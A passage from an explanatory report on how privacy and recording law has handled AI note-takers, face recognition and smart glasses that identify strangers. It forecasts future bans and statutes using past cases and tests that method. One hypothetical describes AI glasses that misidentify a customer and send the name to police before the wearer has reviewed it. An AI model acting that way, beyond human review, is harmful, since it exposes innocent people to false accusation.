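| Searchable memory | Telephone recorders and email archives | The user can ask a question instead of replaying hours of tape |
| Acting on what it perceives | Burglar alarms | It can buy, send or report things that nobody programmed in advance |

Home cameras have come closest to combining the first and third. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* reports on a 2026 lawsuit accusing Google of using its Nest cameras to collect biometric data on millions of passers-by. A passer-by can avoid a fixed camera by crossing the road, but this does not work with someone wearing a camera and walking the same way.

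Automatic transcripts can turn a conversation into evidence. In February 2025 an engineering company in New Jersey dismissed Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, in a video meeting. After she left the call, the AI note-taker Fireflies kept recording, and it later sent her a transcript of everything her three colleagues went on to say. One of them hoped that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". In August 2026 she sued for sex discrimination. Supporters of one-party consent have long argued that recordings can expose wrongdoing, and her case is a good example. But nobody decided to record that part of the conversation or to send it to her. The person who set up the software had not switched it off.

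In 2023 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using face recognition for security for five years. The company had used it to look for shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or accused customers whom the system had wrongly matched. The commission acted under its general power against unfair practices. Recording laws did not help these customers because the stores could lawfully film them, and the harm came from the false matches and how staff acted on them.

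If an AI agent acts before any staff member has reviewed its decision, it is less clear who is at fault. Suppose a shopkeeper's glasses misidentify a customer and send the name to the police before the shopkeeper has read it. Defamation and negligence law could both apply, and under either a court would consider what the shopkeeper knew or should have checked. The shopkeeper could argue that he knew nothing about the message, and the maker of the glasses could argue that he had chosen the setting that allowed them to send it.

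### Whether existing law is enough

General laws have already covered many technologies that their drafters did not foresee. Judges are applying a 1967 statute about telephones to software that joins video meetings, without new legislation. An Illinois law written with fingerprints in mind kept face recognition off home cameras. Data protection law covers any processing of a person's data by any device, and the Rite Aid order required only a general rule against unfair practices. Private lawsuits supply the enforcement that the FCC lacked in 1947. Damages of $5,000 per violation give a company that transcribes the calls of a million Californians reason to be careful. A statute written for today's smart glasses could also be out of date by the time it took effect, like the bills against driving with Google Glass. TechnoLlama takes roughly the same view of Europe, that general laws can cope,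 and expects the difficulty to be enforcement.

That difficulty is serious, and the same blog describes the "practical impossibility" of exercising rights against someone you cannot identify. Plaintiffs in the note-taker cases at least knew who had been in the meeting with them, and could find out later which software the others had used. A woman whom a stranger identifies on a train will learn of it only if he tells her, and lawsuits cannot deter him if she never finds out.

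Companies could also design products to avoid the old tests. For example, a company could build glasses that recognise faces on the device itself, without storing the data, training on it or sending it to an outsider. In most American states, its customers could then learn the names of people they passed without breaking a recording law, because those laws depend on how the information travelled and who kept it. In Europe, the company would need to show that each wearer was acting privately and that the company itself had no part in the processing, which would be difficult but perhaps possible. The wiretap claims are also uncertain. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has argued to the Ninth Circuit that the 1967 act covers only telephone communications, according to its *Drummer v. CoStar Group Inc* (2026) page. If the court agrees, claims over video meetings could fall while those over calls to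 pizza restaurants survive.

Existing law covers what AI hears reasonably well, particularly in states that require everyone's consent to record a conversation, but it is much weaker on what AI sees. The only American rules that would clearly stop someone wearing smart glasses from naming strangers are a few biometric statutes, and most Americans live in states without one.

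## What the record can and cannot forecast about AI

In most American states, a company could sell glasses that name strangers without breaking any recording law. A standard way to forecast whether legislators, judges or doormen would then step in is to look up how similar cases turned out before considering what makes this one different.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates this with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped a team write a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they needed 18 to 30 months to finish. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had known these facts but had not applied them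 to his own project.

*Reference class forecasting* uses how often each outcome occurred in similar past cases (the reference class) as the starting rate for a new case. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) assumes by default that a new project will do no better or worse than past ones, and makes adjustments afterwards. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum. Nobody has good histories of 20 devices that let people see or hear others in a new way, so any figures for glasses will be rough, but calculating them still shows which assumptions matter most.

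### A forecast for glasses that name strangers

Six past cases can serve as the reference class for forecasting what would happen if a company widely sold glasses that tell wearers the names of people around them: telegraph taps (from 1861), the Kodak (1888), police telephone taps (1895), telephone recorders (1938), Google Glass (2012), and Facebook and Ray-Ban's glasses (2021).

With so few cases, raw percentages mislead. If no court system banned any of three earlier devices in its first year, the raw percentage is zero, but a ban on the next device is still possible. Laplace's *rule of succession* corrects for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so *s* successes in *n* cases give an estimated chance of (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). One success in six cases becomes 2/8, or 25%.

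| Outcome | Counting from first appearance | Counting from wide use | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another major court system bans the glasses within 1 year | 0 of 3 cases: 20% | 1 of 2: 50% | 80% |
| A state or national statute restricts naming strangers with them within 3 years | 1 of 6: 25% | 3 of 5: 57% | 70% |
| The U.S. Supreme Court rules on a use of them, or a law about them, within 10 years | 0 of 5: 14% | 1 of 4: 33% | 25% |

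Only the camera devices count towards court bans, because a telephone line has no entrance where a device could be turned away. For the statutes, a past case counts as a success if legislators acted against the device or the misuse that made it notorious. Only California's telegraph act of 1862 came within three years of a device's first appearance. New York may also have banned telephone tapping in 1895, and including that would raise the chance of a statute in that time from 25% to 38%.

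Dating each case from wide use gives later start dates for most cases, such as 1900 for the Brownie and 2025 for camera glasses. Google Glass drops out because it never reached wide use. New York's portrait law of 1903 now counts as a success. So does a 2026 Utah act against smart glasses in schools, which LexisNexis' *Privacy concerns about smart glasses catch legislators' eyes* describes. The Utah act is the weakest of the three successes because it covers only one kind of place, and without it the chance would be 43%. *Olmstead*, the wiretapping case, becomes a success for the Supreme Court because it came eight years after a third of American homes had a telephone.

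The choice of start date more than doubles the estimated chance of a statute, and the right date depends on how the company launches the feature. A new model would start with few wearers, as Facebook's did in 2021. But a company could instead add face recognition to glasses people already own. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reports that code for Meta's Name Tag feature had been in the company's AI app, on 50 million phones, since January 2026. Meta said it had made no final decision. If it had switched the code on, wide use could have begun almost at once.

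There seems to be about an 80% chance that at least one more very large court system will ban smart glasses in the next year. *New York is the first US state to ban smart glasses* (Moon, 2026) reports that New York banned them in all 1,240 of its state and local courts, and the courts of England and Wales followed in August. Two such bans in about a year suggest a rate of two a year. If bans arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next year is 1 − e^−2, or 86%. Spreading the same two bans over the five and a quarter years since Facebook's glasses went on sale gives only 32%. The recent pace is the better guide, because wearers were rare for most of that time and other institutions are still adopting bans. *Britain bans smart glasses from parliament* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Britain's Parliament will bar them from 7 December. The estimate is 80%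 rather than 86% because the courts most worried about recording may already have acted. It excludes courts that already ban smart glasses, although their rules would cover the new glasses from the day they went on sale.

For the statute, LexisNexis counted at least ten states that considered bills on smart glasses in 2026 and names one that enacted a law, which is roughly 10% a year for each interested state. Few of these bills concern naming strangers. One in Pennsylvania would require a recording light, according to Android Authority's *Lawmakers push for mandatory smart glasses recording lights*, and one in Illinois, which passed both chambers, restricts driving with smart glasses, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *General Assembly Passes Giannoulias Measure Targeting Emerging Distracted Driving Threats*. If the rate is halved to 5% to allow for this, the chance of at least one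 enactment among ten states in three years is 79% (1 − 0.95^30).

This is too high if states pass or reject bills together, which they often do because their legislators read about the same scandals and hear from the same lobbyists. Popular bills can also fail late. California's governor vetoed a bill against using smart glasses to record people without permission in places such as changing rooms, according to LAist's *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026). An estimate of 70% allows for both problems. If the period began in 2024, when the Harvard students identified strangers through Meta's glasses, about one legislative session would remain, and the same calculation would give 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

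A Supreme Court ruling is harder to foresee because the Constitution binds governments, and these are consumer glasses. A constitutional case would require police to use them or somebody to challenge a law against them. The chance that such a dispute starts early enough is perhaps 60%, and the chance that the Court then takes it and decides it in time is perhaps 40%, for a combined chance of 24%. Both numbers are guesses. The main reason not to go lower is that the Court ruled on searches of mobile phones in 2014, seven years after the first iPhone.

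### Testing the method on camera glasses

A forecaster who used this method in September 2021 to predict the response to Facebook's new glasses, knowing only what had happened up to 2015, would have had five earlier cases to work from. Two of them, the Kodak and Google Glass, are useful for predicting how venues would respond.

The *Brier score* measures such forecasts by squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

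| Event by December 2026 | Past cases | Forecast | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A venue bans the glasses | 2 of 2 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| Venue bans come before any general statute | 2 of 2 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| A legislature passes a statute about them | 1 of 5 | 29% | Yes, in Utah | 0.51 |
| A regulator questions the maker within a year | 0 of 5 | 14% | Yes, in Ireland and Italy | 0.73 |
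| A national government plans to ban them in public places | 0 of 5 | 14% | Yes, in Norway | 0.73 |
| The U.S. Supreme Court rules on them | 0 of 5 | 14% | No | 0.02 |

The average score is 0.35, worse than answering 50% every time. The forecaster does well on venue bans, although the bans took four and a half years to appear, longer than the three years from the Kodak to the beach ban or the 11 months for Google Glass. The order is less clear than it appears in the table because Utah's act is a statute from the same year as the first court bans. However, it covers only schools, so it works much like a venue rule.

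The forecaster could have avoided the mistake about regulators. Four of the five cases began before data protection authorities existed, so only Google Glass is relevant. The authorities wrote to Google 14 months after the announcement, just missing the one-year limit, but only a few months after the first deliveries. Counting from those deliveries gives one success in one case, which makes the chance 67% and improves the score to 0.11. The G7 data protection authorities' *G7 DPAs compendium of approaches on smart glasses* (2026) says that authorities had been studying the risks for several years, so they were prepared in a way that no office was in 1888 or 1895.

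No equally simple change would have predicted Norway's plan. The plan is also narrower than a ban on the product, because the government would allow private use and was considering exceptions for vulnerable groups, as ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026) reports. Parliament still has to vote on it. No country had banned smart glasses completely by August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Could Meta Ray-Bans be banned in Europe?*. Australia's government decided against an import ban. Its attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, left bans to local councils and businesses, a choice The New Daily (2026) criticised for making them carry the cost.

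The three worst scores all come from underestimating how much officials would do, which is a reason to raise the estimated chance of a statute on glasses that identify strangers. But the test is not fair, because anyone writing the questions in 2026 already knows the answers. The average depends a good deal on which questions are chosen. Adding one about a complete national ban, which did not happen, would improve it from 0.35 to 0.31.

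### How far the past cases can be trusted

One success in six cases is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes six independent cases when there are effectively about three. Three of the six are forms of wiretapping, and regulators who had dealt with Google Glass in 2013 were better prepared for Facebook's glasses in 2021.

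The cases are also famous because they caused disputes. Suppose historians ignored six other devices because they drew no outcry and no law. The rate for statutes would become one in twelve, and the chance would fall from 25% to 14%. This correction matters more for products that attract less attention, such as AI note-takers that run on a laptop, where the old cases probably overstate how soon legislators would act, than for glasses that name strangers, which have already caused a dispute. In March 2026 three senators demanded that Mark Zuckerberg explain Meta's plans for face recognition (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology*, 2026).

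Because most of the cases are American, the record is a poor guide to countries that already have a general data protection law. Existing law can make a new statute less likely, since legislators can say that the problem is covered. This applies in parts of the United States too. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026) reports that Texas, Illinois and Washington already have their own biometric privacy laws and that the Texas attorney general is investigating Meta's glasses. Ambrose, who opposes special rules for smart glasses, wants Congress to pass a general privacy law. Such a law might protect people from being identified even if the forecast of a specific statute proved wrong.

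Manufacturers can also change smart glasses after selling them, which Eastman could not do with the Kodak. Meta removed nearly all of the Name Tag code from its app one day after WIRED reported on it, though Meta denied that the two events were related. Newspaper criticism of the Kodak never had such a quick effect. A remedy like this may satisfy legislators before they vote, even though Meta could reverse it.

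This remedy depends on a few firms making most of the glasses, and that may change. Kmart began selling camera glasses in Australia for A$89 on 28 July 2026, and they sold out in under a week, according to Clayton Utz's *Widespread Wearables*. If cheap glasses can send their pictures to any face search service, a promise by Meta does not protect people from the wearers of those glasses.

AI capabilities are the hardest difference to adjust for. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts of 2025 AI test scores with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

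Forecasters can therefore get a single year roughly right, but their clear misses here came from expecting too little, and such errors could add up over several years. Those errors would hardly affect the forecast for court bans, which depends on guards and entrance rules, but they would make the three-year forecast less useful. By 2029, people may object to things that a law against naming strangers doesn't cover, such as glasses that guess a stranger's health or income. The ten-year forecast is weaker still. Flyvbjerg admits that his method may fail to predict unprecedented outcomes and that new technologies make the reference class harder to choose.

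### When history is only an analogy

The method works best when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. Glasses that name strangers arguably meet this condition, since they combine a camera with a search service and are as close to the earlier devices as a Kodak was to a telephone tap. An AI agent that buys, reports or negotiates based on what it overhears does not meet it, because none of the six devices acted on what it picked up. Their history can offer an analogy for such an agent but not a base rate.

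Analogies can themselves influence AI policy. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 55 analogies into five categories by the aspect of AI they emphasise, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises his argument by contrasting AI as "our creation" with AI as an "agent". Neither is strictly wrong, but they could lead policymakers to different rules, so he wants policymakers to choose their analogies deliberately.

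The dispute over AI transcription in California supports Maas, because comparing the software to a tape recorder leads to the opposite result from comparing it to an extension telephone. Both analogies come from real precedents, so history alone cannot settle which one applies. The judge in *Ambriz* had to look at what the technology could do.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and matches each to a kind of AI. International controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire, and has physical parts that someone can monitor. The Internet's looser governance may suit AI with minimal risks. For AI that is easy to get but potentially very harmful, Vermeer suggests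 governance like that of genetic engineering and is wary of the encryption model.

Vermeer's test gives different results for different parts of a system that lets glasses name strangers. The glasses are cheap and easy to buy, so controlling them would be hard. But they cannot name strangers without a large collection of labelled faces, which takes far more money and work to build. The Harvard students relied on an existing one. Regulators could therefore concentrate on the few companies that hold such collections, as the EU's AI Act partly does by banning indiscriminate collection of faces.

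Most of the argument about historical analogies for AI concerns nuclear weapons and energy. Hatz (2025), who examines that comparison, notes that people use analogies to explain a technology, anticipate future scenarios and design institutions. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against comparing AI and nuclear technology without considering their historical settings, and argues that history provides lessons but no blueprints. Its main example is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, in which governments adopted the instruments that states would agree to rather than the most foolproof ones.

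The FCC's 1947 telephone beep was a similar compromise, this one with the telephone companies. A forecaster who asked only which warning would best protect callers would have expected a better one.
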